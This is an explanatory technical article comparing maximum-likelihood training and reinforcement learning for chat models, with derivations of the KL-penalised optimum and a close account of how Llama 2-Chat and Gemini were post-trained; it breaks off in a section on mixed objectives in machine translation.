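# Combining maximum-likelihood training and reinforcement learning in chat models

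## The two training objectives

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It goes through two kinds of training. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to give higher probability to supplied texts, such as web pages, books or example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. When the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually run likelihood training first and RL afterwards. They have also added the two losses together, alternated between the two kinds of training, and used the scores to choose texts for likelihood training. The case for any of these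 combinations depends on how the two objectives differ, and most of that difference can be shown in a few lines of mathematics.

### Likelihood training

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, accordingly writes the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

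$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so programs use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

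The maximum-likelihood loss is the average negative log-probability of a fixed set of texts $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens given the lowest probability contribute most. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, minimises this loss over a very large body of general text, usually with no prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the same loss over example answers to prompts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare SFT to behaviour cloning in robotics, where a machine copies an expert's recorded actions. They point out that both methods train the model only to continue from what the expert did,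 whereas in use it continues from its own output. An early mistake can therefore put it in a position that no example covered, and the errors compound.

### Rewards and the policy gradient

RL needs a score for text that no expert wrote. In RLHF, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, which outputs a single number for an answer. The most common kind, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

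$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. This is also maximum-likelihood training, with the annotators' choices as the data instead of text. Meta used a variant for Llama 2 that subtracts a margin from the score difference inside $\sigma$, based on the annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred answer was. Lambert gives the formula in *Lecture 10* of the course accompanying his book. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward,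 a score from an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a test.

RL then treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, and maximises the reward it can expect from its own samples:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The difficulty is that $\theta$ sits inside the sampling. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, and the reward may come from a program with no derivative. A standard identity gets around both problems. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the sum turns back into an average over samples:

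$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

To follow the policy gradient, the program samples some answers, computes their rewards, and moves the parameters so that each answer's log-probability changes in proportion to its reward. Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, so practical algorithms subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, such as the average reward in the batch. A baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The difference between the reward and the baseline, called the advantage, measures how much better an answer is than the model's usual one.

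Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, adds a safeguard for taking several steps on the same batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. It drops the gradient once $\rho$ has moved past $1+\varepsilon$ for a good token or below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. PPO also trains a value model, usually another large language model, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses this prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek, has no value model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's mean. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*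 (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as the main algorithms in current use.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the policy that maximises expected reward $J$ alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few if there is a tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward model and perfect exploration, because the objective does not reward a spread of answers. They grant that one might want only the best output for translation or summarisation, though even there a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. Another problem is that the reward model is imperfect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that the policy can learn to exploit accidental correlations in the reward model and lose its command of natural language.

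The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, normally from the end of SFT. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. The penalised objective is

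$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the prompt left out to keep the notation short. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. An exact KL over all possible texts is out of reach, so programs estimate it by comparing the log-probabilities of sampled answers under the two models. According to Lambert, the first RLHF paper on language models, from 2019, adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL near a chosen target, whereas most later recipes fix a small value.

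This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few steps to derive. Write the KL out and collect terms:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big) - \log\pi(y)\right]$$

The product inside the first logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$:

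$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

Since $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

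In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Optimum, $\beta=10$ | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.9999 |

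At $\beta=1$ the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1\approx2.72$ and $e^2\approx7.39$, which give 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74 before rescaling. B ends up more likely than C despite its lower reward, because the reference model gave B three times the probability of C. Leaving the policy at the reference gives an objective of 0.5, and the optimum gives 0.77. Putting all the probability on C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.3, for a total of −0.3. At $\beta=0.1$ that penalty is only 0.23, and the optimal policy puts almost all the probability on C.

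*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the optimum keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give, and draws from it that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. The last column shows how little that guarantee can be worth. Answer A survives at about one in a hundred million, and no user will ever see it. Dividing one optimal probability by another makes the reason plain, since $Z$ cancels:

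$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this ratio. When $\beta$ is small, a modest difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. If two answers have the same reward, as all correct answers do under a pass-or-fail check, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

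Korbak and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the method succeeded because of the KL term, not reward maximisation, since RL without the term degenerated. That was reasonable given the evidence then, but practice has since moved against it. Lambert shows a run on OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, without the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). The verifiable reward climbs over about a million episodes, while the distance from the reference model rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he considers healthy. Several 2026 recipes for models that use tools also omit the penalty. Lambert attributes this to automatic checks being much harder to exploit than reward models, which leaves the case for a penalty strongest in RLHF, where the reward comes from a reward model.

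### The two gradients side by side

Written as directions in which to move the parameters, the two kinds of training look much alike:

$$\text{Likelihood:}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\qquad\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradients of both objectives contain $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the text $y$ more probable, and the same code can compute it for both. This similarity lets Jiang and colleagues express supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as reinforcement learning (RL) with an unusual reward.

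The two objectives weight texts differently. Likelihood training gives every supplied text a weight of one, so a mediocre example has as much influence as an excellent one, and no text is marked as bad. An answer loses probability only because another gains it. In RL the weight depends on the reward, and after the baseline is subtracted it is negative for any answer worse than average. In the example, the reference policy earns 0.5 on average, so the weights for A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and when A is sampled, the update directly lowers its probability. With a KL penalty the reward in the formula becomes $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every answer (0.77 for all three when $\beta=1$), so subtracting the baseline makes every weight zero, and the expected update is zero.

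The objectives also differ in the distribution under the expectation sign, which determines where $y$ comes from. Text sampled from the current model is on-policy data, and all other text is off-policy, including human writing, another model's answers, and the model's own answers from before its latest updates. The policy gradient assumes on-policy data, so PPO needs its correcting ratio once a batch is even slightly out of date. The likelihood loss can be used on text from any source. That text is usually off-policy, but a developer can also sample answers from the current model and train on them by maximum likelihood, so the choice of loss is separate from the choice of data.

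The source of the data matters most for answers the model rarely gives. Suppose the three probabilities are computed from three adjustable scores, one per answer, by the usual method of exponentiating and rescaling. Likelihood training on answer C then changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9 (times the step size). The expected RL update changes them by −0.3, +0.15 and +0.15. Although C is the best answer, RL raises its score no more than B's, because C appears in only one sample out of ten. If C's starting probability had been one in a million, RL would in practice never have sampled it, while likelihood training could have started raising that probability with a single written example. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a technical blog post, makes the general point that RL needs a starting policy with enough coverage to produce the right answer sometimes, and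 that likelihood training provides one.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both objectives also amount to shrinking a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. For likelihood training, let $p$ be the distribution the texts come from. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + H(p)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the texts are in themselves and does not change with $\theta$. Minimising the loss therefore minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, known as the forward KL. For penalised RL the derivation above has already done the work: maximising $J_\beta$ means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the reverse KL to the reward-tilted reference. Without the penalty this equivalence no longer holds, as Lambert cautions, so it does not describe the recent recipes with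 $\beta=0$.

The direction of the KL divergence depends on what the trainer has available. In pretraining, the trainer has samples of human text but no formula for the probability of a given page. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* proves that, within a large family of divergences, only the forward KL has a gradient that can be estimated from samples alone. In RL, the reward and the reference model give the target probability of any answer up to the constant $Z$, but the trainer has no samples from the target, so the samples must come from the policy itself.

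The direction of the KL divergence affects the best fit only when the model cannot match its target exactly, because both directions reach zero at an exact match. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two equally large humps, centred at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1. The forward KL averages over the target and becomes huge wherever the target has probability and the model has almost none, so the best fit has to cover both humps. It is a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation about 3.2, and its peak lies between the humps, where the target has very little probability. The reverse KL averages over the model's own samples and does not directly penalise the model for missing a hump, so the best fit covers one hump and misses the other. Forward KL is therefore usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of probability.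 When a language model cannot match its target, likelihood training gives some probability to poor text that lies between good examples, while RL drops whole kinds of good answer.

Those labels can mislead when the model has room for more than one peak. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a policy that starts on an "old" peak, representing what it already knows, and trained it only towards a "new" one. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old peak, as the textbook account predicts. By the time overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, forward KL had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak and reverse KL had lost 0.70. When the policy was made of two bell curves, the order reversed. Forward KL pulled probability away from the old peak, for a loss of 0.12, while reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak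 and left the old one largely intact. The simulation used one-dimensional curves, so the sizes of these losses don't carry over to language models, but it shows that neither direction always preserves more of what a model already knows.

The direction of the penalty matters separately from the direction of the overall objective. Suppose the trainer penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Up to a constant, this is the same as adding a likelihood term on text sampled from the reference model, similar to the pretraining-text term that OpenAI added to RL for InstructGPT in 2022. Setting the derivative to zero gives a different optimum, $\pi(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, the three answers have probabilities of about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94,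 whereas the ordinary penalty left answer A with one part in a hundred million. The protection is still limited, since A falls to 0.03 per cent at $\beta=0.001$. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that RL with a forward-KL penalty does not have the mass-covering behaviour of likelihood training, because coverage depends more on the size of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards than on the direction of the KL.

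Measurements from RL runs on language models are consistent with the idea that the ordinary KL penalty is better at keeping a policy from adding answers the reference model rarely gives than at keeping it from losing answers the reference model does give. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL between policy and reference, which the penalty targets, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. A policy can therefore have a low reverse KL even after it has stopped producing some of the reference model's answers.

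## What counts as a hybrid, and how far Llama 2 and Gemini are pure RLHF

Whether a chat model counts as a hybrid of maximum-likelihood training and RL depends on which part of its training one looks at. Even when the RL loss contains only a reward and a KL penalty, likelihood training has produced both the initial policy and the reference model used in the penalty. Developers can use likelihood training before RL, within the RL loss, on samples selected by reward, or between and after RL stages.

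### Four places for likelihood training

Every chat model goes through likelihood training before RL, in pretraining and usually in SFT as well, and RL could hardly start without it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a report on a family of open models from Meta, gives their vocabulary size as 32,000 tokens. An untrained policy choosing among those tokens at random would write any particular ten-token sentence about once in $10^{45}$ attempts, and RL cannot reinforce a sentence that the policy never produces. Likelihood training also keeps some influence during RL, because the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model.

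A developer can also add a likelihood term to the RL loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}(\theta)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the likelihood term, which may be computed on pretraining documents, as in OpenAI's PPO-ptx, or on example answers. Both RL and the likelihood term contribute to every update. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, adding likelihood training on C with $\gamma = 0.5$ changes the expected update to A's score from −0.3 to −0.6, to B's from +0.15 to 0, and to C's from +0.15 to +0.6.

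In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it by maximum likelihood. The reward affects only which answers enter the dataset, because the loss gives every kept answer a weight of one.

The remaining option is a separate stage of likelihood training, between two RL stages or after the last one, to add a behaviour or restore a skill that RL has weakened. The loss in this stage does not include the reward, so the training can also undo some of what RL achieved.

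### The test for pure RLHF

A chat model counts as a hybrid here if the loss in its RL stage includes a likelihood term. In pure RLHF, that loss contains only the reward and the KL penalty, so $\gamma = 0$ in the formula above. A broader definition that counted likelihood training in any of the places above would include every chat model, so it wouldn't distinguish one from another.

This test matters because SFT before RL sets only the starting point and the reference model, and contributes no gradient during RL. If RL makes some useful text less probable, only the KL penalty counteracts this, and it is computed on answers the policy still samples. A likelihood term used during RL keeps raising the probability of its own training texts, including those the policy has stopped producing.

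Unlike the ordinary KL penalty, the reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, counts as a likelihood term, so a stage that uses it fails the test. The loss for PPO's value model does not affect the result, because it fits predictions to rewards and does not raise the probability of any text.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it is RL. Touvron and colleagues count it as one of their two RL algorithms, which would make it an RL stage with a pure likelihood loss. Someone who reserves "RL" for policy-gradient methods would call it SFT on filtered data. It is not pure RLHF under either definition, so the choice of term doesn't change how Llama 2 is classified.

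The test applies to a single training stage, not to a whole model. A developer can run a pure PPO stage between many likelihood stages, which is close to what Meta did with Llama 2.

### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat is the version of Llama 2 that Meta trained for conversation. Meta built it with 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B parameters and released all but the 34B model. It is a good case for the test because Meta published the RL objective and most of the settings.

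Meta began Llama 2's post-training with SFT on public instruction data. It then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set from annotators hired through vendors, and results improved. The loss covered only the answers, and training went through the data twice. Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, partly because, in a check of 180 examples, samples from the SFT model were often competitive with human-written answers. It decided that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing them.

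Touvron and colleagues also had a more general argument for moving on to RLHF, which Lambert quoted in his commentary at the time, Interconnects' *Llama 2*. They argued that annotators vary in skill, that a model trained on their answers learns the poor ones along with the good, and that the skill of the best annotators limits what the model can do. The point about poor answers follows from the likelihood loss, which weights every example equally. The claim about a limit is stronger, and the 180-example check is little evidence that RLHF can exceed that limit, since it showed an SFT model roughly matching its annotators before any RLHF.

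For the comparisons, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person asking but unsafe. Each reward model started as a copy of a chat model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number. It therefore had the chat model's knowledge, which Meta expected would make it less likely to favour invented facts.

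The reward models were only moderately accurate. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the errors were on pairs of answers that annotators rated as close in quality. When annotators had marked one answer "significantly better", the match rate rose to 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety. Accuracy also falls when the chat model writes answers unlike those in the comparisons, so Meta collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training.

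Meta went through five versions of the chat model in this way, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

| Version | Training | Source of the answers for rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| V1, V2 | Rejection sampling only | The preceding model |
| V3 | Rejection sampling only | V2 alone |
| V4 | Rejection sampling only | The latest model, plus the best answers from all earlier rounds |
| V5 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | The latest model, plus the best answers from all earlier rounds |

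According to Touvron and colleagues, each version started from the base model, not from the previous version's weights. V2 therefore learned from V1 through maximum-likelihood training on text V1 had generated.

Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it draws many answers to each prompt, while PPO draws one. PPO has more depth because it draws each batch from a policy updated on the previous batch, whereas a round of rejection sampling draws all its answers from a fixed model before training starts. They add that repeated rounds make this difference less pronounced, since each round samples from a newer model.

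Up to V3, Meta took its training answers only from the version immediately before, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds, including those used to train V1 and V2, and reported that this solved the problem. The team noticed the decline by reading outputs and published no figures for the decline or the recovery. Touvron and colleagues connect it to research on forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as new training changes its weights. But if every version restarted from the base model, changes in the weights from one version to the next cannot explain the decline. More likely, the rhymes disappeared from the data because V2 wrote few good ones or the reward model seldom scored them highest. That would also explain why changing the data was enough to bring them back.

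Only the 70B model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the 70B model's selected answers, so at this stage they were imitating a stronger model, a form of distillation. The data was therefore off-policy for every size except the largest. Meta left studying the effect of this to future work, so readers can't tell from the report how much of the smaller models' quality came from their own RL and how much from copying.

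### The PPO stage

After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model's parameters. The reward was

$$R(x,y) = \tilde{R}_c(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\tilde{R}_c$ combines the two reward models. The combination begins with a switch between the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$:

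$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety risk, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta then applied the logit function, $\log\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, and whitened the results, which normally means rescaling them to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8. If its safety score is 0.16, the rule uses the helpfulness score, and the logit is 1.39. If its safety score is 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.15, the rule uses the safety score instead, and the logit is −1.82. At this threshold, 89% of the answers that the rule flagged on Meta's safety test set were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all the unsafe answers. The tags on risky prompts helped with some of the unsafe answers it missed.

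Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B. Making an answer ten times as probable as it was under $\pi_0$ therefore incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln 10$, or 0.023 at the higher setting and 0.012 at the lower, which is small against rewards with a standard deviation of one. At the exact optimum of this objective, a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds between two answers by $e^{100}$ for the smaller models. The policy had little time to approach that optimum, because Meta ran PPO for only 200 to 400 iterations with a batch size of 512, using held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At about 330 seconds an iteration, the 70B run would have taken between 18 and 37 hours. The short run may well have restrained the policy more than the penalty did, although Touvron and colleagues found the penalty useful for stability and for preventing high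 reward-model scores that human judges did not agree with.

Llama 2's PPO objective is pure RLHF by the stricter test, because it contains a reward and a KL penalty but no likelihood term. Touvron and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for their basic reward-model loss and to support the KL penalty, but they do not include that paper's likelihood term on pretraining text.

### The pipeline around PPO

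The rest of Llama 2-Chat's training includes many maximum-likelihood stages, some of them between rounds of RLHF. After V3, Meta added a method called Ghost Attention because early versions stopped following standing instructions, such as to act as a public figure, after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and sampled answers from the latest RLHF model. It then kept the instruction only in the first message and trained on the sampled answers by maximum likelihood, ignoring the loss on all earlier turns. The resulting model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

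For safety, Meta used context distillation. It sampled answers to risky prompts with an added preface such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained the model to give the same answers without the preface. This made some good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original. Meta's version is therefore another case of likelihood training on samples selected by a reward model.

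Llama 2-Chat uses likelihood training everywhere except in the PPO loss, so "pure RLHF" describes its PPO objective but not its whole pipeline. The likelihood stages also seem to have produced much of the improvement. By Meta's own reward models' scores, Llama 2-Chat was beating ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta had used PPO. Those reward models may have favoured Llama 2-Chat, since Meta had used similar models to select its training answers. When GPT-4 judged the final version, the margin over ChatGPT was smaller, though Llama 2-Chat still won more than 60% of the comparisons. Interconnects described PPO's contribution as a slight edge in some evaluations. These comparisons cannot show what PPO would have achieved starting from the SFT model, because Meta always applied it to a checkpoint that rejection sampling had already improved. For Llama 3, a year later,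 Meta replaced PPO with a preference loss that includes a likelihood term.

The name of a training stage can reveal little about its loss, as one of Meta's safety experiments shows. To find out how safety data in the RLHF stage affects a model, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants, each on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with the share of safety data, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But they trained all six variants by maximum likelihood, using the procedure from their SFT section, with two passes over the data starting from the pretrained model.

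### Gemini

This matters for Gemini, Google's family of models, because Google names its training stages but publishes far less about what happens inside them. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the 1.0 models, describes four steps after pretraining. Google first collects prompts that resemble real use. It then runs SFT on demonstrations written by human experts or generated by a model, sometimes with human revision. Next, it trains a reward model on human feedback, including comparisons between answers and ratings of single answers. Finally, it runs RLHF with the collected prompts and the reward model.

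Reward modelling and RL then repeat. RL pushes the policy towards answers that test the limits of the reward model. Google evaluates the results and collects new feedback to improve the reward model, which then guides further RL. Meta collected its weekly batches of comparisons for much the same reason. Google does not give the number of rounds or say, in its description of the loop, whether SFT was part of it.

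The Gemini Team reports one direct comparison of SFT with and without RLHF. Raters compared answers to image-understanding prompts on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference. The Gemini Pro model for Google's chat app scored +0.223 (± 0.06) when trained with SFT and RLHF, compared with SFT alone. This is decent evidence that the RLHF stage improved on SFT for image understanding. It does not show whether that stage was pure RLHF, because a loss that included a likelihood term could have produced the same improvement.

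The Gemini 1.0 report contains some evidence of likelihood training on selected samples. To produce safety demonstrations, Google gave a language model parts of Google's content policy, had it revise answers and choose between several candidates, and used the results for SFT. This is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a language model's judgement in place of a numerical reward. Whether it counts as a hybrid depends on how broadly one defines a reward, but it certainly goes beyond SFT on human demonstrations followed by RL.

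*Gemini 2.5* (2025) again lists SFT, reward modelling and RL, but reports that Google gave RL more computing power than before. Google also put more emphasis on verifiable rewards and on what it calls model-based generative rewards, which usually means that a language model writes out an assessment instead of only producing a number. It extended RL to tasks with several steps and tool use, and used it to train the models to reason at length before answering. Google says that changes to the algorithm, which it does not specify, made longer RL runs more stable.

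Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash gained 122 and 111 points over their 1.5 counterparts on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Google attributes these gains to its combined improvements, including better data, and does not isolate the effect of RL. It also trained the models of Flash size and below by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token. The distillation loss is closely related to maximum likelihood, but its target is a full set of probabilities instead of a single correct token. Meta and Google therefore both trained smaller models to imitate a larger one, though Meta used selected answers and Google used probabilities.

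"Pure RLHF" would be a poor description of recent Gemini models even if their RL loss turned out to contain no likelihood term, because a growing part of Gemini's reward came from automatic checks and other models instead of human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures, alongside SFT.

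The documents from 2026 add very little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the card for the model released in February, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data. Google (2026), in a public summary of its models' training data, lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, as the Gemini 3 Pro card does.

The post-training sections of the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports and the Gemini 3 Pro card all leave out the RL loss, so nobody outside Google can verify that the RL stage is pure. The published descriptions are consistent with a loss that has only a reward and a KL penalty, but also with one that adds a term on pretraining text or SFT demonstrations. Google presents SFT and RL as separate stages, which is weak evidence for the simpler loss, since InstructGPT also separated the two and PPO-ptx still put a likelihood term in the RL loss.

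Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* states that Google trained the model with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, but it does not specify how Google used those solutions. Google might have trained on them by maximum likelihood before RL, mixed them into the RL loss, or used them only to check the model's answers. Under the stricter test, only mixing them into the RL loss would make the RL stage a hybrid.

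## A pretraining-likelihood term inside the RL loss

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the standard example of a hybrid by the stricter test, because their RL loss includes a likelihood term on pretraining text. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation had added RL and likelihood losses together some years earlier, mostly for other reasons.

### Mixed objectives in translation and summarisation

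In that earlier work, the reward came from a formula such as BLEU (for translations) or ROUGE (for summaries), which counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a human-written reference.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training in two steps. Google first trained a translation model by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it on a mixed objective:

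$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{Mixed}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

The RL part was the expected reward, with the mean reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline. Google kept the likelihood part to stabilise training. From English to French, refinement raised the BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. From English to German, it made almost no difference, with a score of 24.67 before and 24.60 after.

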